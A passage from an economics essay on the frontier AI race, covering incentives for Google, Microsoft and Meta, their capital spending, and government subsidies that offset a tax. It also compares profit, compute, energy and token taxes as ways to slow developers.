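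Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no serious challenger in search, and Arrow's argument probably fitted it better than Gilbert and Newbery's. Gilbert and Newbery's fits better now because several well-funded developers will build AI assistants whatever Google does, so holding back wouldn't preserve its old business. Arrow's result is also weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the new product is a substitute that it sells alongside the old one, as Google does with AI answers and ordinary search.

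However, Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the winner gets a patent and can shut rivals out. No frontier developer has been able to shut out its rivals. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that everyone's models were roughly converging on similar basic capabilities. If so, winning once doesn't protect an established company, and it has to keep spending to keep up with its rivals.

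Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $63.4bn, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). This could mean that Google exaggerated AI's threat to search or that its spending on AI held the threat off. How much Google sees at stake depends on what its managers believe would have happened without that spending.

### Microsoft's fear of Google

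The best evidence of a defensive motive comes from *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an internal Microsoft email exchange that later became a court exhibit. In it, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into Google's lead over Microsoft in training models.

One reason Scott gave was that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, even though it had Google's design to copy. Another was that Google was by then using such models to improve its search results and sentence completion in Gmail. Scott also thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, saying that it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI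 the next month. Redactions cover much of the email, so Scott may have given other reasons.

Microsoft had been much less keen when the threat looked smaller. In 2017 and early 2018, its executives doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but wanted to keep it away from Amazon, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). The technology news site GeekWire quotes Scott's worry that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Microsoft still turned down a large expansion of the partnership because it would have lost too much money. So Microsoft limited what it would pay for defence, and the limit rose when Scott discovered how far Microsoft was behind Google, which is roughly how the formula works when q rises.

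Fear of displacement came up again before Microsoft's next big investment. In April 2022, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, as GeekWire reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit.) But Microsoft also hoped to profit from the investment. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92bn on a total investment of $13bn. With that payoff, the investment would break even at a 14% chance of success. A 50% tax on the return would raise this to 28%, not counting any protection the investment gives Microsoft's other businesses.

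Those other businesses could be worth more than the return itself. Hood wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly from Azure, its cloud computing service. OpenAI has since committed to spend $250bn on Azure.

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI also insures it against losing to OpenAI. If the established company in the example owned the same share of the newcomer, it would get about 19 of the newcomer's 70 after losing, so the amount it gains by winning rather than losing would fall from 100 to 81. This is nearly the same reduction as under a 50% tax on AI profits. Google's shares in Anthropic give it a little of this insurance too. Unlike the tax, though, these investments give the rival more money to race with.

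### Underinvesting and misspending

In July 2024, an analyst asked Pichai whether the industry was building too many data centres. He replied that for Google, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said surplus infrastructure would last for years and Google could use it elsewhere in the business, whereas failing to be at the front would do much more damage.

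This is an argument about avoiding a loss, although Pichai didn't say which business Google might lose. It was also easier to make at the time, because Alphabet's capital spending was $13bn that quarter, compared with $51.4bn in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of the recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of around six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If demand fell short, Alphabet would now have to find other uses for about four times as much equipment before it became obsolete.

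Mark Zuckerberg made a similar comparison in September 2025, in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*. He said "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate (Fortune, 2025), but he thought spending too little was the greater risk. He also considered it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

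Zuckerberg seems motivated more by a wish to dominate than by a need to defend his business. He was explaining his ambition to build superintelligence, and AI assistants threaten Meta's advertising business less directly than Google's search business. Meta (2026) still opened its third-quarter results with its progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", while Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in the corresponding calls from Amazon and Alphabet. A tax on AI profits would reduce what is at stake for Zuckerberg more than for Pichai if Zuckerberg were after money, but less if he wants to be the person who builds superintelligence.

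Executives who say such things in public are also trying to persuade shareholders to accept lower profits now. But they have spent the money.

### The size of the spending and where the money comes from

The four companies have raised their combined capital spending plans for 2026 by roughly $90bn since January. Most of this spending goes on data centres and the chips inside them. The table gives Fitzgerald's record of the companies' forecasts.

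| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft made its small cut in October because other companies delivered capacity late, not out of restraint. In the third quarter the four companies together spent over $210bn, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

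Until recently, these companies could easily pay for their capital spending out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2025, their operating cash flow exceeded that spending by $144bn. In the same period of 2026, the two were almost equal, at $498bn and $497bn, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on their accounts. Fitzgerald also counts finance leases and puts the spending above $515bn. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66bn on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026.

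They have also raised money from lenders and shareholders. Alphabet borrowed $28.7bn in the third quarter and raised another $12.4bn by selling shares, Asianet Newsable reports. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and the software company Oracle together issued $218bn of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest builders of data centres could spend $1.16trn in 2027 and run $163bn short of cash. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares from January, which would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, according to the German stock analysis *Meta-Aktie* (2026).

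So the break-even constraint is beginning to matter even for companies that used to fund themselves, and investors have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in the first trading session after its results. But Alphabet's lenders can rely on search profits for repayment, which a tax on AI profits wouldn't touch. An extra tax on all profits would take cash immediately, though perhaps too little to matter. In the third quarter, Meta set aside $3.1bn for income tax and made $34.9bn of capital expenditures. If a new levy had doubled its tax bill, the extra payment would have equalled about 9% of those expenditures.

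Alphabet would also find it hard to respond quickly to a tax announced now, because it has already committed much of its future spending. At the end of September it had $924bn in future purchase commitments, mostly for equipment, capacity and energy, and another $152bn in leases that had not yet started and similar obligations.

### Finding the AI profit

Taxing AI profits requires separating them from a company's other profits. This is simple for Anthropic, which has hardly any other business, but close to impossible for Alphabet. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that AI cuts across all of the company's main products, including Search and YouTube, and in 2026 he credited AI with increasing the number of searches.

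Google's search revenue rose by $6.8bn, to $63.4bn, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If AI had no effect on search, none of the $63.4bn was AI revenue. If AI caused all the growth, AI revenue was $6.8bn. If search revenue would have fallen by a fifth without AI, because users would have left for ChatGPT, AI revenue was about $18bn. Nobody can observe what Google would have earned without AI, so a tax inspector would have to guess which figure was right. The problem is even harder at Meta, where advertising brought in $63.1bn of the $64.6bn in revenue and the finance chief says that AI recommendations already increase that income.

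The costs are just as hard to divide. Suppose Alphabet had an AI division that earned $30bn from customers and used computing power that cost the cloud division $15bn to supply. If the cloud division charged $15bn, the AI division would make a profit of $15bn and pay $7.5bn under a 50% tax. If it charged $25bn, the AI division's profit would fall to $5bn and its tax to $2.5bn, while Alphabet's total pre-tax profit would stay the same. The tax authority could insist on market prices, which exist for renting servers but not for using Gemini, Google's family of AI models, inside Google's own search engine.

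Profits from AI can also move between companies without anyone trying to avoid tax. When OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, the payment adds to OpenAI's losses and to Microsoft's cloud revenue. A tax on the profits of AI developers would miss what Microsoft earns from these payments. A tax that covered cloud profits would have to separate the profits from AI work, such as OpenAI's training runs, from those from other work, such as processing a supermarket's payroll.

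The legal definition of AI profit affects the incentive as well as the revenue. In the example at the start, the tax reached only the extra 40. But if AI answers replaced the old search engine entirely, the government might count the whole 100 as AI profit. The winner's stake would then fall to 50 instead of 80. A company that felt secure would earn more by keeping its old search engine and its untaxed 60, so this definition could slow it down considerably. It would also give every company a strong reason to argue that its products weren't AI.

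The government could avoid arguments over what counts as AI profit by taxing all the profits of any company that trains frontier models. Alphabet might respond by moving its AI work into a separate company. If it didn't, it could deduct its AI research costs from its search profits. A narrow definition of AI profit would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but miss much of what their richest competitors gain from AI.

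### Spending that meets present demand

Much of this money may have little to do with racing, since a company with customers waiting would build data centres even if no rival threatened it. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed 82% growth in Google's cloud revenue that quarter to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. In the third quarter the revenue grew by 103%, and the cloud division's operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1bn. Azure grew by 48%. Amazon says that most of its $220bn will go to its cloud business, which it expects to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years.

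The $740bn overstates the cost of the race, because it includes data centres that have nothing to do with dangerous racing, such as those that run a bank's software. The companies don't publish how much of their equipment they use to develop frontier models. Even if the share were only a fifth, it would come to almost $150bn in 2026, more than three times OpenAI's expected cash burn.

But some of the customers are themselves racing. OpenAI's $250bn commitment to Azure is present demand for Microsoft, and it is also how OpenAI plans to stay ahead of Google. A tax on AI profits could therefore slow Microsoft mainly through its customers. If the tax frightened OpenAI's investors, Microsoft might build fewer data centres, even if the tax had barely changed what Microsoft itself had at stake.

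Meta doesn't have cloud customers on that scale. It uses most of its computing power for its own products and models, and it said in October that its Muse AI agent was expensive to run and would become profitable only once the agent's costs fell and its revenue grew. Better advertising explains part of Meta's spending, but the rest is a bet on future AI products, so Meta is the clearest case among the four of a company building ahead of demand.

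## Government money and national security

A government can tax the winner of the AI race while also helping to fund the race. If the funding is large enough, it restores the research that the tax prevented. The argument's fourth premise, that no other money replaces the lost investment, is then false.

Naudé and Dimitri's contest gives a rough idea of how much help that would take. With a $100bn prize and research at $10bn a unit (a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.1), a lone win-maximiser does 4 units of research without a tax and 1.5 units under a 50% tax on winnings. Now suppose the government also gives it a grant, S, measured like the costs as a fraction of the prize. The developer adds research until its funders only just break even:

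(1 − t) × a × x / (b + x) + S = c × x

At the old level of 4 units, research costs $40bn and the developer can expect to keep $20bn after tax. A grant of $20bn (S = 0.2) covers the shortfall and brings research back to 4 units. A developer doing 4 units would also pay an average of $20bn in tax, since there is a 40% chance that it owes $50bn. The grant needed equals the expected tax at every tax rate, so a government that returns what it expects to collect undoes the effect of the tax. An 80% tax would otherwise drive the developer out of the race, but a grant of $32bn brings it back to 4 units.

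A profit-maximiser responds differently, and for it the form of the help matters.

| Policy | Win-maximiser: units of research | Profit-maximiser: units of research |
|---|---|---|
| No tax and no help | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| 50% tax on winnings | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| The tax and a $20bn grant | 4.00 | 0.58 |
| The tax, with the government paying half the research bill | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| The tax, with an untaxed contract that earns the winner $50bn | 4.00 | 1.24 |

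The profit-maximiser keeps the grant without doing more research, because the money doesn't make extra research more worthwhile. It would do more if research were cheaper or the reward were bigger. Paying half of its research costs takes about $6bn of government money, while the tax raises about $14bn on average, so the government can cancel the slowdown and still have money left over.

Governments help AI companies in four main ways. Tax breaks and subsidies lower the cost of racing, and subsidies in the form of cash or share purchases also reduce how much companies must raise from private funders. Government purchases mostly raise the reward for racing. Help with land, power and permits lowers costs and saves time.

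### Federal write-offs

The main American tax break lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. President Trump's 2025 tax law made this permanent for equipment acquired after January 19th 2025 and also let companies deduct domestic research spending immediately, according to Money Talks News' *Companies Earn More, Pay Less Tax*.

Corporate tax receipts have since fallen while profits have risen, though the size of the fall depends on the month. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) put it at 16% for the first four months of the fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) put it at 23% after seven months, from $255bn to $197bn. Fortune (2026) reported a fall of $89bn in August, but over the whole fiscal year it was about $70bn, or 16%, which left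 receipts at roughly $382bn. The decline probably narrowed because the law had already reduced companies' payments in the last months of the previous fiscal year.

The budget office attributes the fall to the larger deductions, which outweighed the growth in receipts it would otherwise have expected. The New York Times' *Corporate Tax Revenue Falls Even as Profits Soar Under Trump* (2026) links the fall to AI investment in particular. The S Corporation Association, a business lobby, disputes that anything unusual is happening. Its *The Expense Cycle* (2026) calls such swings cyclical and shows that receipts had already dropped from $530bn in 2024 to $452bn in 2025. But the budget office had forecast a further decline to $404bn in 2026, and the result was about $22bn below that.

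The companies that build the most data centres benefit most. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), from an institute that campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, counts $18.7bn in tax breaks for Microsoft in 2025, $18.4bn for Alphabet, $17.4bn for Amazon and $13.7bn for Meta. In *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, Michel objects to the method. He argues that a firm that spends all its earnings on a new factory has no money left over that year, and that it is only deducting the cost sooner for tax purposes than it does in its accounts.

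Michel is right that most of the money is a matter of timing, so these totals are a poor measure of the offset. Suppose a company buys $100bn of servers and would otherwise deduct a fifth of the cost each year, starting immediately. At the 21% federal rate, the full write-off saves it $21bn in tax this year instead of $4.2bn. But it then has nothing left to deduct over the next four years, so the extra $16.8bn is in effect an interest-free loan. If borrowing would otherwise cost the company 10% a year, the loan is worth about $3.5bn, which makes the servers 3.5% cheaper, not 21%. The true figure is lower because the older rules already allowed faster deductions than this example assumes.

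A company has to pay the loan down only when it cuts its spending on servers. If it spent a steady $100bn a year, it would always owe the government about $42bn, and it would owe more if its spending grew. This makes the write-off more useful to a company that is short of cash than its effect on prices suggests. However, the independent laboratories have no taxable profits yet, so for now they benefit mainly if cloud companies pass on some of their savings.

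Other federal tax breaks don't reverse over time. Seven Democratic senators say that a research tax credit cut Meta's tax bill by $6.6bn between 2023 and 2025. They cite news reports that Meta told the tax authorities its AI data centres were experimental "pilot models". Meta's spokesman defends the claim, arguing that the company can't simulate the testing these buildings need. If the authorities accept the claim, the credit is a genuine subsidy, because it directly reduces Meta's tax bill and Meta never has to pay it back.

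By contrast, some tax breaks reward companies for purchases they have already made. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected companies to claim $16bn in 2025 for purchases made before the tax law passed, according to *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says* (2025), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office. This money works like the grant in the table. A win-maximiser might spend it on chips, but it gives a profit-maximiser no reason to buy more.

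### State sales taxes

More than 35 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax or offer a similar tax break. The tax is often 6% or 7%, and companies replace much of the equipment every few years, so the exemptions save them a lot of money.

Most states did not know how much revenue they were giving up through tax exemptions for data centers. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136m in 2025, but it cost $1.6bn, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. (TechRadar's *They seem to have more money than God* gives both figures for 2026, but CBS News got its figures from the state's tax department.) Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2bn, TechRadar reports, and Texas lost just over $1bn. In 2021 Virginia had expected to lose $57m.

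These sums are large for the states but small compared with the investment. Fortune (2026) reports that companies put roughly $37bn into Ohio data centres in 2024 and 2025. The exemption cost the state about $2.2bn over those two years, or 6% of the investment. In the contest, a 6% sales tax and a 6% tax on winnings reduce research by almost the same amount. If every state exempted everything a developer bought, and the federal write-off made it another 3.5% cheaper, the two breaks together would offset a tax on winnings of about 9%, but only a small part of a 50% tax.

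These tax breaks also exist already, so a new tax would still slow developers compared with today unless governments increased the breaks in response. But raising the ordinary corporate tax rate would automatically make one of them, the write-off for equipment, more valuable. If the rate rose from 21% to 50%, writing off $100bn of servers in the first year would save a profitable company $50bn in tax that year instead of $21bn.

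An Ohio exemption may also have little effect on the race as a whole, because a company that didn't get one could build in Indiana instead. Companies that can choose between states will often move rather than build less. Industry executives say in the Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* that the exemptions help determine where a data centre goes. The accounting firm EY compared 15 states and found that effective tax rates on data centres ranged from 1.2% in Ohio to 16.9% in California.

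Matthew Gardner of ITEP goes further and writes that there is "no evidence whatsoever" that companies need tax breaks to build AI data centres. This gives only limited support to the case for a profits tax. If companies would build just as much without the breaks, the breaks don't offset much of the tax's effect, but companies also aren't very sensitive to costs, so a tax that raised their costs by a similar amount wouldn't slow them much either.

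Several states are now withdrawing their tax breaks for data centers. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed an attempt by legislators to end the state's sales-tax exemption in 2025, but paused new applications in May 2026. The speaker of Ohio's House, a fellow Republican, considers the exemption unnecessary, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. New Jersey's senate unanimously approved $500m in credits in 2024, then voted 35–4 in August 2026 to cancel the half that remained. Arizona and Illinois have also paused or ended exemptions. Ian Boccaccio, a tax adviser to the industry, calls the opposition "a passing fad" and expects it to be over in two years.

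Virginia's legislators agreed in June 2026 to tax the electricity that data centres use, but they capped the tax and kept the existing tax breaks (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). A national tax on AI profits could easily be combined with government support for AI companies in the same way. Legislators who want revenue have no reason to object if another part of the budget helps those companies move faster.

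### Contracts, shares and permits

Defence contracts are still a small part of developers' income. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200m each. For OpenAI, the full amount would have equalled about 1.5% of its revenue that year. The department also divided the work among four suppliers, which makes it less important to come first. A single huge contract for the most capable system would increase the reward for coming first. If the government also taxed the profits from that contract at 50%, the contract would need to earn the winner $100bn, rather than $50bn, to offset the tax in the earlier table.

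The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9bn, most of it grants that Intel was already due to receive. Intel doesn't build frontier models, but the same arrangement with a developer would be equivalent to the tax and grant in the contest. Half of the lone win-maximiser's winnings is worth $20bn on average. If the government pays $20bn for half the shares, private funders need to supply only the other $20bn, and the developer does 4 units of research as before. A public stake therefore slows the race only if the government pays less than the shares are worth. Under Senator Sanders's levy, the government would pay nothing for its shares, whereas a government that buys shares to strengthen an industry will usually pay close to the market price.

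Permits and electricity may matter more than either. An executive order of July 2025 offered federal land for data centres and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews. If these measures brought the prize half a year closer, investors who want a return of 15% a year would value it about 7% more, which would offset a tax on winnings of about 7%. A developer whose rivals were still waiting for a grid connection would benefit more, because it would also get a head start. Faster permits cost the treasury almost nothing, so a government could offer them alongside a heavy profits tax without a subsidy showing up in the budget.

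### Foreign governments' money

A foreign developer may get help from a government that doesn't collect the American tax. In the contest, a foreign rival with 25% higher costs took over once the domestic tax exceeded 20%. If the rival's government pays just over 11% of the rival's costs, a 10% tax is enough for the rival to take over. If it pays more than 20%, the rival takes over even without a tax.

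China supports its AI and chip industries in several ways. The third phase of its state chip fund began in May 2024 with RMB344bn (about $47bn). In 2025 the country's three policy banks, which lend and invest to carry out government policy, provided RMB500bn for projects in several fields, including AI. Shanghai announced RMB600m in vouchers for computing power in July 2025. The Financial Times reported that November that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

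Vouchers help smaller companies rent computers, and the chip fund pays for factories, so most of this money doesn't go to whichever laboratory seems likely to win. But cheap power and better Chinese chips would reduce costs for every Chinese developer, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has complained about a shortage of chips, not of money. A chip fund addresses that shortage more directly than a cash grant would, though it takes years.

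Gulf states have put much of their money into American companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round at Anthropic in 2025. Abu Dhabi is also supplying land and power for a huge data-centre campus that OpenAI will use. Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, in 2025. Gulf funds would pay an American profits tax through the companies they invest in, like any other shareholder. However, a state that also wants access to American chips or influence with American developers might keep buying shares even if the tax made them a poor investment.

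Europe's public money funds AI work that is further from the frontier. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20bn fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models in Europe. It hoped to raise €200bn in total, mostly from private investors.

### What the governments want

A tax on private profit affects these governments differently depending on whether they want commercial leadership, military advantage or independence from foreign suppliers, though most want some of each.

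A government that wants commercial leadership hopes for profitable companies, well-paid jobs and exports. The tax reduces the profits its developers keep, but the government receives the money. It may therefore treat the tax as something developers owe in return for its support, and give much of the revenue back to them. Like Senator Rounds, it will worry most about tax rates in other countries.

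Military advantage has no market price, so a system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks could be worth a great deal to a defence ministry without earning anyone a profit. If the state pays for the research itself, a tax on profits just moves money from one public account to another. The tax can still raise the price of military AI indirectly, because armed forces rely on models that private investors paid for. Under a heavy tax, those investors would provide less money, and the ministry would have to decide whether to make up the difference.

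Unlike the other aims, independence doesn't require winning. A European government that fears losing access to American models needs a good system that it controls, not the best one in the world, so it is less desperate about who comes first. But it will also pay for a laboratory that private investors would have abandoned, which has the same effect on the contest as the intermediate prize. If a government offers $20bn for an adequate system, and the chance of getting only such a system is again set at d = 0.5, a lone win-maximiser facing a 50% tax does 2.5 units of research instead of 1.5. States seeking independence could therefore keep several runners-up in the race when a tax would otherwise have driven them out.

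China's chip fund looks mostly like an attempt to become self-sufficient, since American export bans limit what Chinese companies can buy. The Gulf states want new income to replace oil, so a tax should matter more to them. American policy mixes commercial and military aims. In late September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. If Congress imposed a profits tax on AI over his objections, his administration could still speed up permits and sign larger contracts.

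### Why the offset may stay small

Offsetting a heavy tax would cost governments far more than they now spend. To cancel out a 50% tax on winnings, a government would have to pay half of the research costs, which would be $428bn for the $856bn of computing power OpenAI plans through 2030. The third phase of China's chip fund is about as large as OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 alone, and less than a tenth of what the four largest American technology companies plan to invest this year. A dollar buys more in China, where engineers and construction cost less, but not ten times more.

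Voters would also notice subsidies large enough to cancel a heavy tax. Ohio's $1.6bn was enough to cause outrage, and members of both parties in the House of Representatives have warned the Treasury that Meta's research credit could subsidise spending that would happen anyway. Congress seems very unlikely to tax AI companies heavily for being too rich and then send them hundreds of billions of dollars. But existing kinds of help could easily cancel a light tax of 5% or 10%, and few people would notice.

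Governments can withdraw support more easily than they can repeal a tax, since a governor can pause an exemption without waiting for the legislature. But a pause mostly affects future projects. Ohio, for example, stopped taking new applications but still planned to consider one that was pending. Like the tax, a pause is better at discouraging new entrants than at stopping companies that have already started to build.

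Security can also be a reason for restraint. A government that fears a rival's AI may also fear that its own will escape control, or that an accident will look like an attack. The United States and China agreed at the end of their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither side agreed to slow down, and Trump's remark about brakes came the next day. But the agreement suggests that both governments see some danger in the technology itself as well as in each other.

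In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles, although both were willing to spend very large sums on security. Each side expected the other to respond to new defences by building more missiles. Profits and taxes had little to do with the decision. If AI developers come to depend more on state money, similar agreements may become more useful than a tax, because they can change what the states themselves want to buy.

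### A treasury's own interest in the race

A profits tax also gives the government a share of the profits. If the prize is $100bn and the tax is 50%, winning is worth $50bn to a developer instead of $100bn, but the treasury gets $50bn if a domestic company wins and nothing if a foreign one does. The country as a whole still has $100bn at stake.

Suppose a safety rule would lower the domestic developer's chance of winning $100bn in profits by 10 percentage points, but would prevent accidents that would cost the public $4bn on average. Under a 21% tax, the rule costs the treasury $2.1bn in expected revenue, so a finance minister who weighs that against the $4bn supports it. Under a 50% tax, it costs $5bn and she opposes it. The higher tax has made the government less cautious, even though it has made the company more so. The tax rate doesn't change her decision if the possible disaster is costly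 enough. A rule that prevents a 1% chance of $1trn in damage is worth $10bn to the public, so she supports it at either rate. Nor does the rate matter if she counts the company's profits as a gain for the country, because she then opposes the $4bn rule under any tax.

American states have shown that this can happen. They sued tobacco companies for making people ill, and under the resulting settlement cigarette companies make annual payments to state governments. A few years after the lawsuits, in 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12bn bond before it could appeal against a verdict for misleading smokers. The company warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 of them asked the court to reduce the bond.

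Some local governments already depend on AI in this way. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, expects $1.3bn in tax revenue from them this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Opponents say that the state's tax exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in, but the county and the state have separate budgets, so Loudoun can gain even if Virginia loses. The Western Journal's *Data Center Cash Cow Dries Up* quotes President Trump as saying that a town that wants to "get rich" and pay lower taxes should want a data centre.

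The federal treasury is far less dependent on revenue from AI. Corporate taxes of all kinds brought in only about 6% of its revenue between October 2025 and April 2026, and AI developers' profits were a tiny part of that. It has a stronger interest in the growth AI could bring. The government ran a deficit of nearly $2trn in fiscal 2026 and paid about $1.14trn in net interest, Money Talks News reports. Modelling by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner finds that faster growth from AI could leave America's debt about 50% of GDP lower after 30 years than it would otherwise be, according to Hindustan Times. An indebted government would find that tempting whether or not it had a special tax on AI profits.

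But AI could also reduce government revenue. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour, through income and payroll taxes. If AI replaces workers faster than it creates taxable profits, the government loses money, and a finance minister might welcome a slower transition to AI. A tax on AI profits would insure the government against that loss, making the transition easier to pay for and giving the minister less reason to slow it down.

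How much this matters depends partly on where the revenue goes. Senator Kelly's fund would pay for unemployment benefits and worker programmes that people would come to rely on, so any rule that reduced AI profits would threaten their benefits. A government could avoid some of the pressure to protect those profits by using the money to pay down debt, since nobody's benefits would then depend on the companies staying ahead.

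## Taxes on computing power and on AI use

A profits tax lowers the reward for winning the race, while a tax on computing power raises the cost of taking part. A developer owes a compute tax whenever it buys or uses the taxed computing power, even if it never earns or seeks a profit. The tax can therefore slow a founder who wants power or fears a rival, as well as one who wants to get rich.

Suppose a developer values winning at $150bn, of which $40bn is profit and the rest is power and prestige. Another $10bn of compute would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth $15bn to it. Even under a 100% tax on profits, the extra chance is worth $11bn, so the developer buys the compute. A 60% tax on compute raises the price of that compute to $16bn, so the developer doesn't buy it.

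A tax on compute and a tax on winnings can have the same effect on a developer whose funders must break even. If all research spending in Naudé and Dimitri's contest goes on compute, a 100% compute tax cuts a lone win-maximiser's research by the same amount as a 50% tax on winnings. With a $100bn prize, each tax raises $15bn on average, but the compute tax raises it at the start, whoever wins. A treasury that already has its money has less reason to oppose a safety rule that might make a domestic company lose the race.

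If a patron funds research with $40bn and expects nothing back, a tax on winnings leaves research at 4 units. A 100% compute tax, by contrast, halves what the money buys and lowers the chance of AGI from 40% to 33%. The patron would have to pay another $40bn to restore the old level. A government funding its own laboratory can do so at almost no net cost, because it collects the tax itself.

Alphabet could normally deduct a compute tax from its profits, so a $10bn tax would cost it only $7.9bn at the US corporate rate. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic would bear the whole cost. The law could remove this disadvantage by denying everyone the deduction.

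### What each tax would discourage

The most direct version taxes the compute used in training runs above a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, prefers a tax that rises faster than the size of the run, because he thinks the greatest danger comes from scaling up training. Suppose the first $100m of compute in a run is exempt, the next $900m is taxed at 50% and anything beyond that is taxed at 200%. A $1bn run would then cost $1.45bn and a $2bn run would cost $4.45bn, while small models for everyday use would not be taxed.

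The EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both set thresholds for training compute, using it as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. A developer could still stay just below a threshold and improve its model in other ways, for example by letting it work for longer on each answer. Taxing all training would remove the threshold, but Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the tax would also fall on companies that adapt someone else's model to their own business, which is often useful and rarely part of the race.

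A chip tax is easier to collect, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and Mowshowitz adds that it would help the government keep track of those chips. But it would raise computing costs for a hospital as much as for a frontier developer. If buyers pay the tax only at purchase, it doesn't apply to chips already in data centres. It then favours whoever owns the most chips when it begins, and gives buyers a reason to stock up beforehand.

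Senator Warren wants to tax the energy that data centres use, with larger sites paying more. In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), she names no rate and says America would "stay competitive in the AI race", so she isn't trying to slow it. An energy tax would also do little to slow developers. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of compute, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise that cost by only 10%. Developers could respond by using more efficient chips. Faivre and Cen count better efficiency as a benefit of such taxes. It would help the local grid, but it wouldn't slow developers, because they would get more computing from each kilowatt-hour.

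*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) sets out Senator Wyden's plan to tax data centre operators' receipts at a low single-digit rate. Its most useful idea is a way to tax companies that use their own data centres and so have no customer receipts. For the largest ones, the tax authority would estimate minimum receipts from the site's running costs plus a profit margin, then tax the higher of the estimate and actual receipts. Without a rule like this, Google could train Gemini on its own servers untaxed while a rival that rented servers paid. The plan would also end immediate write-offs for new data centres. Wyden's staff expect the construction boom to continue anyway.

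A tax on large training runs fits the racing argument best, but none of these politicians proposes one. Ramzanali lists ten taxes and fees on data centres and two on chips, but none of his 34 headings is a tax on training runs.

### How a token tax can favour stronger models

Developers charge many customers by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. A tax on tokens falls on the use of finished models, so it misses most of the work of building them, as Faivre and Cen point out. It can even increase demand for stronger models.

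Suppose a small model needs 10,000 tokens to do a job and costs 10 cents per thousand tokens, so the customer pays $1. A stronger model needs only 2,000 tokens but costs 75 cents per thousand, or $1.50 for the job. The customer chooses the small model. With a tax of 10 cents per thousand tokens, the small model costs $2 and the strong one $1.70, so the customer switches. The strong model's developer has gained a customer because of the tax and has more reason to train an even stronger model.

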